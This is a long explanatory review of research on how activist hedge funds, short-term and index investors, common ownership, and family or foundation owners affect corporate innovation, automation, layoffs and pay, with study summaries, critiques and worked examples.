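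Trian spent about $8 million on a proxy contest for four board seats at the chemicals company DuPont, more than two years after it first bought shares. Coffee and Palia report that Trian wanted to split the company and close its central research laboratories. Trian narrowly lost the vote in 2015, but DuPont, under pressure from the campaign, agreed to spin off a large chemicals division, return billions of dollars to shareholders and reorganise its research. DuPont said it had already planned the payout.

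### Comparing targets with similar companies

The most detailed study of research after activist hedge fund campaigns is *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2018). Brav and colleagues started with 1,770 campaigns between 1994 and 2007 and kept the 553 whose targets had at least one patent and had recently spent money on research. About a third of these targets were high-technology companies.

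Each target was paired with the company most similar in size, market value relative to assets, profitability and recent change in profitability, chosen from companies in the same industry and year that no activist had targeted. Before the campaigns, both groups spent about 7 percent of their assets on research and filed between one and two patents a year on average.

Brav and colleagues then followed each pair from five years before the campaign to five years after, and compared the two firms' changes. A target can therefore show a gain even if it files fewer patents, as long as its partner's patenting falls further.

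In this sample, the median fund held its stake for 717 days, or about two years. A quarter of the funds left within 420 days, and a quarter stayed for more than 1,299 days. The comparison therefore continues for about three years after a typical fund has sold.

### Less money, more patents

Compared with the matched companies, targets' research spending fell by about $11 million a year, a fifth of the average. Targets also sold businesses and cut capital spending, so research as a share of assets hardly changed. They filed about 15.1 percent more patents, and each patent received about 15.5 percent more citations. The gap in patents became clear in the second year after the campaign.

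The gain in patents is small in absolute terms. At least half the companies filed none in the year before the campaign, so Brav and colleagues added one to every count before taking the logarithm. For a company that had filed one patent a year, the estimated gain is one extra patent about every three years. In their online appendix, Brav and colleagues also use a method designed for small counts and estimate a gain of about 10 percent.

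They use "more efficient" to mean that targets got more patents, and better-cited ones, from less research money. They infer this by combining the two results. Dividing one percentage by the other to get a rise of over 40 percent in patents per dollar would be misleading, because a few large spenders dominate an average in dollars, whereas the logarithm gives small companies much more weight. The companies that cut research spending the most may therefore not be those whose patenting rose.

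The spending figures are also incomplete, because more than half the yearly records in the accounting database lack a figure for research. Brav and colleagues entered zero for a missing year if the company had reported research spending in another year. Among campaigns up to 2002, patents rose by about 17 percent, while research spending fell by $1.6 million, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

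### Narrower portfolios and new jobs for inventors

The increase came mainly from companies whose patents had covered many technologies. They filed 23.2 percent more patents, compared with a statistically unclear increase of 6.2 percent at companies with a narrower range. The growth was concentrated in the technology where each company already had the most patents.

Targets also sold an extra 0.64 percent of their patents each year, on top of a usual rate of about 0.8 percent. They were especially likely to sell patents far from their main technology. Citations to the patents they sold had dropped by the year of the sale, then recovered under the new owners. Three years after the sale, each received about a quarter of a citation more per year than in the year of the sale. Similar patents that the targets kept did not recover, which suggests that the buyers could make better use of the ones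 they bought.

Inventor departures from target companies also rose by about 6 percent relative to the matched companies, and arrivals rose by about 9 percent. Inventors who stayed at targets increased their output by about one more patent over three years than those who stayed at matched companies. Those who left also seemed to do better in their new jobs, although that evidence is weaker. But the data include only inventors who filed patents both before and after the campaign. They omit researchers who lost their jobs and never patented again, so the figures may make the moves look more productive and less harmful to inventors than they were.

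Within three years of a campaign, 33 percent of targets had replaced their chief executive, compared with 20 percent of matched companies. The new chief executives at targets stayed about ten months longer than new ones elsewhere, and chief executives at targets came to own slightly more of their company's shares. Pressure from a short-term owner may therefore have left some companies with managers who had more reason to think ahead.

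### Did the funds cause the change?

Activists often buy into companies after several bad years, and such companies tend to recover anyway, a pattern known as mean reversion. To account for this, Brav and colleagues compared the activists' targets with companies whose profitability had recently fallen by a similar amount. Patenting did not rebound at those companies, so mean reversion alone is unlikely to explain the increase at the targets.

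The results could also be biased because companies that fail or get taken over disappear from the accounting data, leaving only the successes. Targets with patents disappeared no more often than their matched companies, but activists' other targets disappeared more often than their matches, mostly through acquisitions. Patent records also still attribute a company's inventions to it after a buyer has absorbed it.

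Managers might have been planning the changes already. To test this, Brav and colleagues looked separately at hostile campaigns, in which managers resisted the fund. The funds may also have been good at picking companies that were about to improve. To test that, they examined 79 cases in which a fund with a large passive stake switched from Schedule 13G to Schedule 13D. The fund's holding usually changed little at that point, but the fund could now press for change. They compared these companies with others in which activist funds stayed passive.

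| Change relative to comparison companies | All 553 targets | Hostile campaigns (23% of targets) | Passive funds that turned activist (79 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending per year | $11 million lower | $14 million lower | Not tested |
| Research as a share of assets | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| New patents | 15.1% more | 14.8% more | 11.6% more |
| Citations per patent | 15.5% more | 13.5% more | 17.4% more |

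The estimates are similar, though less certain in the smaller groups. If there were no real effect, gains as large as those in hostile campaigns would appear by chance about 9 percent of the time, and gains as large as those after a fund switches to activism about 5 percent of the time. The switch is a clever test, but funds choose when to make it, and a fund might turn activist because it has just noticed that a company's laboratory is doing well.

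Brav and colleagues also used the delay between filing a patent and receiving it, typically about two and a half years. Patents that a company filed before the fund arrived should be similar whether the Patent Office approved them shortly before or shortly after its arrival. Yet share prices rose by about 0.3 percentage points more on approvals that came after. Investors apparently expected the company to make better use of similar inventions once the fund had invested, though they could have been mistaken.

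### The dispute over long-run value

More patents do not guarantee more profit. In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang examined the five years after activist campaigns and found no evidence that early gains came at the expense of later performance, even when the campaigns pushed companies to invest less.

deHaan, Larcker and McClure (2018), in *Long-term economic consequences of hedge fund activist interventions*, argue that the benefits are also hard to find. They studied 1,964 campaigns between 1994 and 2011. Targets' share prices beat those of similar companies by 5.4 percent around the filing date and by 5.9 percent over two years. But most of the lasting gain came from the smallest fifth of targets, which had an average market value of only $22 million and beat similar companies by 36 percent. The larger targets rose by 4.4 percent at first but were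 1.6 percent behind after two years, a gap that could easily be chance.

About 19 percent of the targets were taken over within two years, and the shares of those companies beat the market benchmark by 26 percent, weighted by company size. Their shareholders may have gained from the price a buyer paid, without any improvement in how the companies worked.

deHaan and colleagues also re-examined profits. Profitability at targets had typically been falling for three years, while it had been rising at the companies with which earlier researchers compared them. If both trends then fade, targets will appear to improve even if the activist does nothing. When deHaan and colleagues matched companies on the recent trend in profitability as well as its level, the improvement disappeared. They could not find a suitable match for 288 targets, so this result leaves out some of the most unusual companies.

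This criticism does not overturn the patent results, because Brav and colleagues had already matched companies on the trend in profitability and deHaan and colleagues did not count patents. DeHaan and colleagues also did not find that activists destroyed value or consistently cut research. However, Baker (2021), in *The Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, compared activists' targets with similar companies and found no gain in operating performance or long-run returns, while payouts to shareholders rose and investment and employment fell. *Disentangling the effects of hedge fund activism* (2020) reports a short-lived rise in profitability, a lasting fall in operating cash flow and lower research spending.

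Bebchuk defends campaigns that reduce investment, arguing that managers tend to invest too much. Coffee and Palia reply that this view of managers as empire builders is out of date because companies now pay executives differently.

### Companies that cut research out of fear

Coffee and Palia also argue that for every company an activist targets, several others probably cut research to avoid becoming the next target. They did not measure this, and their cases mainly show what targets do. In 2014, for example, the drug maker Allergan was resisting a bid from the activist fund Pershing Square and Valeant, a rival drug maker that spent only 2.7 percent of its revenue on research. Allergan announced that it would cut its own research from 16 or 17 percent of sales to about 13 percent.

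In the *Review of Finance* article *Governance Under the Gun*, Gantchev, Gredil and Jotikasthira tested how the threat of an activist campaign affects companies that have not been targeted. Threatened companies cut capital spending and cash holdings and paid more to shareholders, and their profitability and valuations rose. The researchers regard this as useful discipline, since managers learn from the mistakes of targeted companies. The results support Coffee and Palia's claim that activists influence companies they never invest in. However, capital spending is not research, and the higher valuations suggest that the cuts did not harm shareholders.

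Fear of activists could also distort the comparison of targets with matched companies. If a target cuts research by 20 and a matched rival cuts by 5 because it fears activists, the estimated effect is a cut of 15. The estimate would then understate activism's effect on the target and leave out the rival's cut.

### What patents miss

Coffee and Palia doubt that less research can produce more innovation. They suggest managers under pressure may file more patents to justify their research budgets. Brav and colleagues' citation results are some evidence against this explanation, because padding the count with trivial patents should lower the average number of citations per patent. But citations cannot show what a company would have discovered if it had continued a project it abandoned.

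Newer evidence suggests targets give up some of their most ambitious work. Ferracuti, Standridge and Vashishtha examined 639 campaigns at 487 companies that do scientific research. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science* (2026), they report that targets published 14 to 20 percent fewer scientific articles over the next five years. The Fuqua School of Business' *How Hedge Fund Activism Leads Companies Away From Basic Research* puts the drop at 20 to 30 percent. Both accounts report the steepest decline in the most influential journals. Patent filings stayed roughly stable, so counting patents alone would have missed the change.

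Companies might have continued the research and kept it secret, so Ferracuti and colleagues also looked at drug development. They classified each potential drug by how closely its chemical structure resembled those of existing drugs. After a campaign, drug makers pursued 31 percent fewer novel compounds and 133 percent more "me-too" drugs, which closely resemble existing ones. The total amount of drug development did not change.

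This seems to conflict with Brav and colleagues' finding that the share of "exploratory" patents in targets' main technologies rose by about 4 percentage points. But they define "exploratory" by what is new to the company. A patent qualifies if at least 80 percent of its citations are to patents that the company neither owned nor had cited in the previous five years. A drug maker that begins imitating a rival's compound could meet that test without discovering anything new to science.

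Patents also cover only a company's own inventions. A patent database does not show whether a target adopted another firm's software a year earlier or cancelled the trial that would have exposed the software's faults. We can therefore learn little from Brav and colleagues' results about how activists affect companies that buy most of their technology.

### Cutting waste, cutting risk, or both

The sale of neglected patents and the gains at companies with scattered research suggest that activists cut waste. The move from novel drugs to imitations suggests that they also cut risk, and a single decision can cut both waste and risk.

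Suppose a laboratory costs 10 a year and makes discoveries worth 8 to the company and 12 to everyone else. Closing it saves the company 2 a year, but society as a whole loses 10. Shareholders would call the laboratory waste, and an owner planning to stay for thirty years would have the same reason to close it as one planning to sell next month. The owner's horizon matters only if the laboratory would eventually have repaid the company and investors could not see this in time.

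Brav and colleagues divided activist campaigns into thirds by how long the fund stayed. Patents rose by about 12 percent in the third where funds left soonest and 17.5 percent in the third where they stayed longest, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Funds may also stay longer when the company is doing well, so the longer stay may not have caused the larger increase.

The evidence on research spending after the funds leave is more suggestive. Coffee and Palia cite work by Allaire and Dauphin, who found that research spending at targeted companies that remained independent fell for two years, then rose in the third, by which time most of the funds had sold. If the companies had cut only waste, they would have had little reason to start spending again, although they may have spent the money on different projects.

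## Natural experiments on investors' horizons

Most short-term investors sell their shares within months and, unlike activist funds, never contact the company, so they influence it mainly through the share price. *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (Bushee, 1998) tested whether managers cut research to meet the profit targets such investors watch.

Managers were less likely to cut research when institutions of all kinds held more of the shares. Bushee reasons that professional investors see profit gained by cutting good research as bad news. Managers were more likely to cut research only where transient funds held an extremely large part of the company. McConnell and Wahal (1998), in *Do Institutional Investors Exacerbate Managerial Myopia?*, also concluded that institutional shareholders allow managers to invest more in research and equipment than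 individual shareholders would.

These studies cannot establish causation because funds choose which companies to own. Bushee later found that transient funds preferred companies that derived a larger share of their market value from profits expected in the next four years. Such companies may have little research worth protecting, so the funds' choice of companies, rather than their pressure on managers, could explain the research cuts. Natural experiments can help separate these two explanations.

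### Joining a stock index

Index funds buy shares in the companies on a published list, such as the Standard & Poor's 500 list of large American companies. When a company joins the list, these funds have to buy its shares regardless of its prospects.

Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, found more innovation at companies with more institutional ownership. To test whether the investors were the cause, they used membership of the S&P 500, which raises institutional ownership. Innovation also rose with the extra ownership that membership predicted, according to their 2007 draft.

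They also tested two explanations for the effect of institutional ownership. The first is that institutions might make lazy managers work harder. Competition does that too, so institutions should then matter least in fiercely competitive markets. The second is that institutions might make it safer for managers to take risks. A risky project can fail through bad luck, and shareholders who know little about the company may dismiss its chief executive anyway. Investors who follow the company closely are better able to tell bad luck from bad management. The data favored the second explanation, because institutional ownership had a larger effect in more competitive markets. Chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profit when institutions held more of the shares.

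The method's weakness is that companies usually join the S&P 500 after growing large and successful, and success can bring both new investors and new patents. The test also measures how much institutions own, not how long they hold their shares, although many of the new shareholders were probably patient, since Bushee found that quasi-indexers favor companies in this index.

In *Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value*, Cremers, Pareek and Sautner (2020) followed companies that joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, and compared those that gained many transient shareholders with those that gained few. The companies that gained many cut long-term investment relative to the others and reported higher profits. Their share prices rose for a while and then fell back.

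According to Cremers and colleagues' 2017 draft, companies cut research to report higher profits and beat expectations. When the short-term investors left, research spending recovered, and the gains in profit and share price disappeared. This partly supports Stein's theory that managers who care about today's share price sacrifice later profits. But investors in Stein's model expect managers to do this and are not fooled, whereas the temporary rise in share price suggests that these investors were fooled.

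A company's size determines whether it joins the Russell 2000, but transient funds decide how much stock to buy in each company that joins. They may buy the most in companies whose profits are about to jump, then sell afterward. That would produce a similar pattern even if the funds had no influence on managers.

### Companies with short-term investors after tariff cuts

Giannetti and Yu (2020), in *Adapting to Radical Change*, asked whether short-term investors might help a company whose market changes suddenly. They studied listed American manufacturers between 1981 and 2011, using cuts to US import tariffs as the sudden change. A tariff cut lets foreign rivals sell more cheaply, and no single American company controls its timing.

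Giannetti and Yu counted a cut as large if it was more than twice the industry's median yearly cut. For each company, they measured the percentage of shares that transient funds held in the year before the cut, which averaged 10 percent. They then compared companies in the same industry after the same cut.

In one of the simpler estimates, sales growth fell by 1.9 percentage points in the year after a cut at a company with no transient shareholders. Growth did not slow at a company with 9 percent of its shares held by transient funds, and it rose by about 2.4 points at one with 20 percent.

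The table uses the estimates with fuller adjustments to show how much companies differed after a cut when transient funds held about ten percentage points more of their shares.

| Outcome after a large tariff cut | Difference with more transient shareholders | Average across the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth in the following year | 2.3 percentage points higher | 9.2% |
| Growth in buildings and equipment in the following year | 3.1 percentage points higher | 10.6% |
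| Major new products announced per year | 0.04 more | 0.29 |
| Executives joining or leaving, as a share of the team | 1 percentage point more | 14.1% |
| Market value relative to assets, long term | 0.15 higher | 2.16 |
| Profit relative to assets, long term | 2.7 percentage points higher | −9.3% |

The result for executives is the least certain because it is barely statistically significant at the loosest conventional level. Average profit is negative because the sample includes many companies with heavy losses; the median is 3.3 percent.

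Companies with more transient shareholders also filed more trademarks after a cut. They did not make more acquisitions overall, but were more likely to buy companies outside their own industry. Their patenting rose too. Before the cuts they had fewer patents than similar companies, as Bushee's results would suggest, and the increase roughly closed the gap.

The direction of the long-term results is more consistent than their size across versions of Giannetti and Yu's paper. In the earlier version, which covered up to five years after a cut, the gain in market value was less than half as large as in the later one, and the gain in profit was about half as large. In the earlier version, employment growth also fell less at companies with more transient shareholders.

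### How the threat of selling could work

Giannetti and Yu's explanation depends on the fact that short-term funds may need cash at any moment, for example because clients withdraw their money. A fund that waits until it needs the cash may have to sell after everyone else, at a worse price.

Suppose two funds hold equal stakes in a company whose shares are worth 100 on average. Buyers will pay 98 a share for the first stake and 94 for the second, because they want a larger discount for holding more shares. If both funds sell today, they get 96 each on average. A fund that waits while the other sells will get 94 if it needs cash next month and 100 on average if it does not. It should sell today if it thinks the chance of needing cash is above two thirds. An investor who will never need the cash has no reason to sell at 96.

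A tariff cut makes a company's future less certain, which raises the chance that a fund holding its shares will do badly, lose clients and need cash. Funds may therefore rush to sell before anyone knows whether the company will suffer. Giannetti and Yu compare this to the way depositors discipline a bank because they can withdraw their money at any time.

Managers whose own wealth depends on the share price want to prevent a rush to sell, and they can do so by showing early that the company is adapting, with a new product or executive. Long-term investors can also threaten to sell, but they wait to see whether the company is losing ground, so their threat works more slowly. Under this explanation, the funds need no special knowledge of the business and may never carry out the threat.

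Giannetti and Yu found that, after a tariff cut, stock analysts forecast higher profits for companies with more transient shareholders, and even the more pessimistic forecasts were higher. The benefit of transient shareholders for sales growth was also more than twice as large at companies where the chief executive's wealth was most sensitive to the share price. The difference was less clear for investment.

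Neither test directly measures whether managers react to fear of a sell-off. Giannetti and Yu offer a simpler explanation, that companies catering to short-term investors report frequently and may make decisions faster. In that case, the company's existing habits would explain its faster response, rather than the threat of selling.

### Did the funds simply pick adaptable companies?

Funds that trade often may be good at finding companies that cope well with change. Giannetti and Yu checked whether companies with more transient shareholders were already growing faster in the three years before a cut, and found no difference.

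Transient ownership four or five years before a cut also predicted faster growth afterwards, although the funds that held shares then could hardly have foreseen the cut. Transient funds trade mainly with one another, so a company can keep the same proportion of them while the individual funds change. Companies that had once had many transient shareholders but had since lost at least half of that ownership gained no advantage. This suggests that the funds have to be present to matter, although they may have left because those companies were weakening.

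In 2001 American stock exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, which made frequent trading cheaper. Short-term funds then increased their holdings most in large and medium-sized companies, and Giannetti and Yu found the same benefits when they counted only that increase. However, China joined the World Trade Organization in the same year, so larger companies may have begun to cope differently with imports for reasons unrelated to their shareholders.

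Companies with above-average numbers of transient shareholders went bankrupt, left the stock market or were taken over less often than the others, so survivorship bias does not explain the result either.

Family ownership could also have distorted the comparison, if transient funds avoid family-controlled companies and families resist change. In the earlier version, companies with larger family stakes lost more sales growth after a cut, but the final paper reports no evidence that they reacted differently. The advantage associated with transient shareholders was about the same in both versions.

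### Weisbach's objections

In the conference slides *Discussion of "Adapting to Radical Change"*, Weisbach welcomes the study as one that "turns the literature on its head", since earlier research presumed that long-term shareholders were better for companies than short-term ones. His main doubt is whether the study measures investors' horizons at all. Most earlier research was about how concentrated ownership is, and large shareholders tend to stay for a long time. A company with many transient funds usually has many small shareholders, so its managers might be responding to the lack of a large shareholder who would protect them.

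The final paper answers part of this by showing that the results hold after controlling for the concentration of institutional ownership. They also hold when Giannetti and Yu replace Bushee's categories, which depend partly on the size of stakes, with a measure based only on how often investors trade. On that measure, the advantage in sales growth is almost five percentage points. Large, stable investors brought no comparable benefit.

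Weisbach also asks why the same logic would not apply in good or average years. If the threat of a sell-off makes managers try harder, it should do so whenever a company is uncertain about its future. Giannetti and Yu reply only that they take no position on normal times. They think pressure for early results helps when speed decides which companies keep their customers, and may do harm otherwise.

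Weisbach thinks economists' concern about selection is a little overblown here, and would rather know what the results mean and whether horizon explains them. In the slides, Weisbach also questions the reliance on American data, citing a friend's view that corporate governance in Korea would be hopeless without a large long-term shareholder.

### When rival employers share the same owners

Investors with any horizon can affect a company's decisions through the other companies they hold shares in. Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in several companies. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *From Shares to Machines*, studied what happens when those companies hire from the same pool of workers.

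They assume that managers try to maximize not only their own company's profit but also part of the profit of other companies their shareholders own:

φ_f = π_f + Σ λ_fj π_j

Here φ_f is what company f's managers maximize, π_f is its own profit, and π_j is the profit of another company j. The weight λ_fj increases as the two companies' shareholders overlap more, and the sum covers all the other companies. If no shareholders overlap, every weight is zero and managers consider only their own company's profit.

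In the model, each company is large enough for its hiring to affect local wages. Suppose a worker costs 50,000 a year, and hiring one more raises the yearly pay of every worker in the area by 5. A company with 1,000 staff then pays them 5,000 more, so the new worker costs it 55,000 in total. A rival employer with 2,000 staff also has to pay 10,000 more. If the two companies share enough owners for λ to be 0.25, the first company's managers count a quarter of that 10,000, and the new worker seems to cost 57,500. A machine that does the job for 56,000 a year is then worth buying, although it would not have been without the shared owners.

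Common ownership encourages automation even if the machines have not improved, but only if the companies hire in the same place. Otherwise, one company's hiring does not affect the other's wages.

To test this, Emmens and colleagues used 53 mergers between investment institutions from 1990 to 2010. If one fund holds 5 percent of a company and another holds 5 percent of each of eight employers in the same area, a merger of the funds gives the company and those employers a common owner. The funds presumably merged for business reasons unrelated to any one company's plans for automation.

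The sample covers 1,923 listed American companies with patents. Emmens and colleagues used a text-classification program to identify patents on inventions that carry out a process independently. In an average year, 43 percent of the companies had at least one such patent. After a merger that gave local rival employers a common owner, the yearly chance of filing one rose by 22.7 percentage points. The chance did not clearly change when the newly connected companies hired in different places. The increase also came from patents on production methods rather than new automatic consumer products, as the wage explanation predicts.

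Employment growth also fell, but the estimate is hard to accept at face value. It implies that the merger of two minority shareholders took an average company from growing by about 15 percent a year to shrinking by about 9 percent. The estimated fall was similar for companies that hired in different places, although it was not statistically significant in that smaller sample of 267 yearly company records, against 764 for local rivals. The wage mechanism therefore has good support from the patents but much less from the employment figures.

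Several of the mergers happened around the financial crisis, when companies had other reasons to automate, but the patent result held when Emmens and colleagues used only data up to 2006. They do not show how managers learn about their shareholders' other investments or why they would act on that information. Like other patent studies, theirs leaves out machines and software that companies buy.

Investors with shares in many rival employers often hold them for a long time. In 2001, CalPERS held shares in about 1,990 companies and had held 98 percent of them for at least two years. Such an investor may have less reason than others to want its companies to race for customers, as the earlier pilot example showed. But it may have more reason to want them to replace workers, since it benefits when wages fall across its portfolio. Patient owners and short-term owners could therefore both favor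 automation, for different reasons.

### Ordinary years and sudden technological change

The Russell 2000 study is the better guide to ordinary years. It suggests that an influx of short-term investors leads managers to postpone spending that pays off later, and the trial of a new system is that kind of spending. The companies in Giannetti and Yu's study also patented less when there was no upheaval. The evidence on fund mergers applies to ordinary years too, because the extra automation followed from a change of owners rather than a change in technology. But it concerns how widely owners spread their investments, so it should not count as evidence about their horizon.

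Giannetti and Yu study the events closest to a sudden technological change, and their results favor short-term investors. But these events, large tariff cuts, were common. They occurred in 4,670 of the 13,327 yearly industry records, or about 35 percent, and at least once in nine industries out of ten. The advantage may therefore come as much from frequent, moderate increases in competition as from upheavals. The earlier version of their paper also examined deregulation in service industries, where transient shareholders again brought faster sales growth. The estimated effect was even larger there, but it was less precise and came from a smaller sample.

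The two kinds of evidence can be consistent even when researchers use the same event. Giannetti and Yu also used entry to the Russell 2000 to predict short-term ownership, and found that such ownership helped companies after tariff cuts. But in the earlier version of their paper, this method produced an effect on sales nearly four times as large as the direct comparison did. A difference that large suggests that index entry may have affected these companies in ways other than through short-term ownership.

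Responding to AI also carries different risks from responding to a tariff cut. New products and new executives may disappoint, but an automated system can injure customers or make thousands of wrong decisions before anyone notices. Giannetti and Yu mostly measured responses that investors can see, such as product announcements and acquisitions. Their results support the prediction that companies with short-term investors will start sooner and scale faster when a technology threatens their market, but provide no evidence on testing. By their measures, a company that released a poorly tested system and kept its customers would count as having adapted well, unless the damage later showed up in its own accounts.

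## Layoffs and job security under different owners

A company can also respond to falling sales or a new machine by laying off staff. By Stein's reasoning, owners who plan to sell soon have less reason to avoid layoffs than owners who plan to stay. Long-term owners may also profit from a reputation for keeping staff.

### Steady work in exchange for lower pay

Some companies keep staff through years when there is too little work for everyone, and pay them less than other employers would. Economists call this implicit insurance because the promise of steady work isn't written into a contract. Ellul, Pagano and Schivardi (2018), in *Employment and Wage Insurance within Firms*, trace the idea back at least to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. In the mid-1970s, Baily and Azariadis built formal models of it in which owners tolerate risk better than their workers do.

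Suppose a worker can earn 50,000 a year at an ordinary company. In one year out of five, business is bad, the company dismisses the worker, and the worker earns only 35,000. The worker's income averages 47,000. A second company pays 47,000 every year and dismisses nobody, which is a better deal for anyone who dislikes risk. It pays 3,000 less than the ordinary company in each of the four good years, and 7,000 more than the work brings in during the bad year. Over five years, this leaves it 5,000 better off than the ordinary company, or 1,000 a year for each worker.

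When a bad year arrives, though, the second company can save 7,000 by breaking its promise. Its staff will stop trusting it and ask for 50,000, so it loses the 1,000 a year from then on. An owner who will leave within seven years gains by breaking the promise, but one who will stay longer does not. Workers who understand this will accept lower pay only if they expect the owner to stay.

The owner also has to keep control. *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms* (Sraer and Thesmar, 2007) draws on an argument by Shleifer and Summers (1988) that a company open to takeover cannot make credible promises to its workers, because a buyer would not feel bound by them. A foundation, or a family with enough votes, can block a takeover. Workers can sometimes enforce the promises themselves. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2014), reviewed by Ellul and colleagues, found that white-collar and skilled manual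 workers were protected from layoffs and pay cuts in German companies where employees had equal representation on the supervisory board.

Pagano, in *Risk Sharing within the Firm*, names four limits on this kind of insurance. Public unemployment benefits reduce workers' need for it, workers with safe jobs may stop trying, firms may break their promises, and workers with strong bargaining power may not accept the lower pay.

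### Family firms when sales fall

Sraer and Thesmar tested the theory by comparing changes in employment with changes in industry sales at about 420 listed French companies a year between 1994 and 2000. When industry sales rose or fell by 10 percent, employment moved by 2 to 3 percentage points less at companies run by a founder's heir than at widely held companies. Heirs were also about 8 percentage points less likely to leave the job in a given year than chief executives of widely held companies, so their staff had good reason to expect them to stay.

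Founders were just as unlikely to leave, but employment at the companies they ran was not clearly steadier, so a long horizon alone does not seem to produce steady jobs. Founders' companies were younger and growing faster, and may have had less established relationships with staff to protect.

The result for heirs is weaker than it looks. Their companies' sales also moved less with the rest of the industry, so the companies had less need to cut jobs. The data cover only one downturn, which ended in 1996, and the expansion that followed. Some of the steadiness in employment may come from slow hiring in the good years.

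Bassanini, Breda and colleagues (2013), in *Working in Family Firms*, measured dismissals directly, using French employer records that separate them from resignations, retirements and the end of temporary contracts. They combined these records with a survey that asked managers of workplaces with at least 20 staff what kind of shareholder was the largest. Most of the workplaces belonged to unlisted companies. In the survey, 8 percent of family firms changed owner between 2002 and 2004, compared with 19 percent of the others, which supports the idea that families keep their firms longer.

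Family firms had lower dismissal rates than other companies, and when they shrank, they relied less on dismissals and more on hiring fewer people. If ten people leave a company of 100 and are not replaced, it ends up with 90 staff, just as it would if it had dismissed ten, but the people who lose out are those looking for work instead of those who already have jobs. Sraer and Thesmar used employment totals, which don't show whether a company shrank through dismissals or reduced hiring.

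Ellul and colleagues extended the comparison to 7,822 companies in 41 countries between 1988 and 2013, about 30 percent of them family firms. In the 2017 draft, they report that when industry sales fell by 10 percent, companies without a family owner cut employment by 1.4 to 2 percent, while family firms in countries that paid no unemployment benefits cut it by 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

As in France, family firms' sales moved less with the industry than other companies' sales did. When industry sales changed by 10 percent, sales changed by about 4 percent at family firms and 6 percent at other companies. Ellul and colleagues therefore repeated the test with unexpected changes in each company's own sales. In this test, family firms in countries without benefits protected employment almost completely, which suggests that they were sheltering staff and had not simply chosen safer lines of business.

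Public unemployment benefits weakened this protection. Where the unemployed received half their previous pay, family firms protected jobs about a third less than where they received nothing. Other companies did not change their behaviour significantly when benefits changed. This fits the theory, because workers who can rely on the state have less reason to accept lower pay for a secure job, and only family firms could offer them that exchange. The pattern also appeared within countries that changed their benefits, so lasting national differences cannot explain it.

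Family owners bore the cost of protecting jobs. When sales fell, their firms' profits, dividends and cash reserves absorbed more of the drop than those of other companies. Ellul and colleagues quote President Obama's praise for a family business in Warroad, Minnesota, which kept all 4,000 of its employees through the recession while the owners gave up some pay and perks. But family firms protected jobs less during banking crises, presumably because they could not borrow to cover the cost. Protection can also vary within a company. In Italy after the 2008 crisis, family firms did more than others to safeguard workplaces near headquarters (D'Aurizio and Romano, 2013).

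### Staff turnover at foundation-owned companies

A foundation that can neither sell nor lose its company should be able to make the most credible promise of job security. Børsting and Thomsen (2017), in *Foundation ownership, reputation, and labour*, used 11.2 million yearly records from 2000 to 2012, drawn from Danish government registers that match employees to employers. Employees of foundation-owned companies had been with their employer about 0.6 years longer than comparable employees elsewhere. The overall average was 5.5 years.

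Børsting and Thomsen also report lower "separation rates" at foundation-owned companies, 11.0 percent compared with 12.8 percent before the financial crisis and 8.5 percent compared with 12.0 percent after it. They define the rate as the percentage of employees who were not at the same company a year earlier. Taken literally, that counts arrivals rather than departures. Arrivals and departures are about equal when a company's size is stable, but in a crisis a company can stop hiring while it dismisses people. This might explain why the rates fell after the crisis, which surprised Børsting and Thomsen. The lower rate at foundation-owned companies could then partly reflect less hiring.

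Even if the figures do count departures, they mix resignations with dismissals, so the study cannot show that foundation-owned companies "fire them less often", as Thomsen claims when citing it. In Germany, Draheim and Franke found no significant difference in hiring and firing between foundation-owned and similar companies. They point out that employees of foundation-owned companies do avoid the layoffs that follow takeovers.

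Foundations also allow large job cuts when business worsens. As Børsting and Thomsen were finishing their paper, Novo Nordisk announced 1,000 layoffs because of price competition in the United States.

### Do workers pay for their security?

If workers accept lower wages in exchange for job security, companies with safer jobs should pay less. The table compares pay at three kinds of company with pay at other companies.

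| Companies | Pay gap before adjustment | Pay gap after adjustment for staff and company characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Listed French companies run by a founder's heir | About 10% lower | 4–5% lower |
| French family firms, mostly unlisted | About 20% lower | 2.4% lower |
| Danish foundation-owned companies | About 3% higher | About 7% higher |

Most of the French pay gap comes from the kinds of workers and workplaces in family firms. The rest could reflect differences in ability that payroll records miss, so Bassanini and colleagues followed workplaces from 1998 to 2004, when 17 percent of them moved into or out of family ownership. Average pay rose by 4.9 percent at those that left family ownership and fell by about as much at those that entered it. Companies' earlier profits, productivity and pay did not predict the direction of the ownership change. Bassanini and colleagues conclude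 that workers' willingness to trade pay for security explains a substantial part of the pattern.

Ellul and colleagues found that family firms paid about 6 percent less than other companies where the government provided no unemployment insurance, and that the gap narrowed as benefits became more generous. This pattern is better evidence for implicit insurance than the average pay gap, because family firms have no obvious reason to hire weaker staff only in countries with poor benefits. However, more than half the companies had no pay data. Family firms also protected wages less than other companies did when sales changed, so their employees kept their jobs partly by accepting lower pay in bad years.

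In Denmark, by contrast, employees of foundation-owned companies seem to have both longer tenure and higher pay. Education may explain some of the pay gap, because these employees had about six months more schooling and the comparison adjusted for age and sex but not for education. The adjusted gap was also only marginally significant. Draheim and Franke found no difference in average pay in Germany.

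A foundation may also be a generous employer because nobody personally receives the profit that lower wages would create. Børsting and Thomsen found that higher wages were associated with slightly lower profitability at foundation-owned companies relative to others, but longer tenure was not. Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly found higher wages in companies protected from takeover. This generosity could disappear when the company needs to save money, since workers have given up nothing in return for it.

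### Institutional shareholders and the size of the workforce

Long-term investment funds do not seem to provide implicit insurance. *Institutional Investors' Horizons and Corporate Employment Decisions*, by Ghaly, Dang and Stathopoulos, uses a statistical model to predict how much each American company's staff should grow or shrink in a year, given its financial position, and then measures how far the company departed from the prediction. The gap is 6 percentage points if the model predicts a cut of 10 percent and the company cuts 4 percent, or if the model predicts growth of 10 percent and the company grows by 4 percent.

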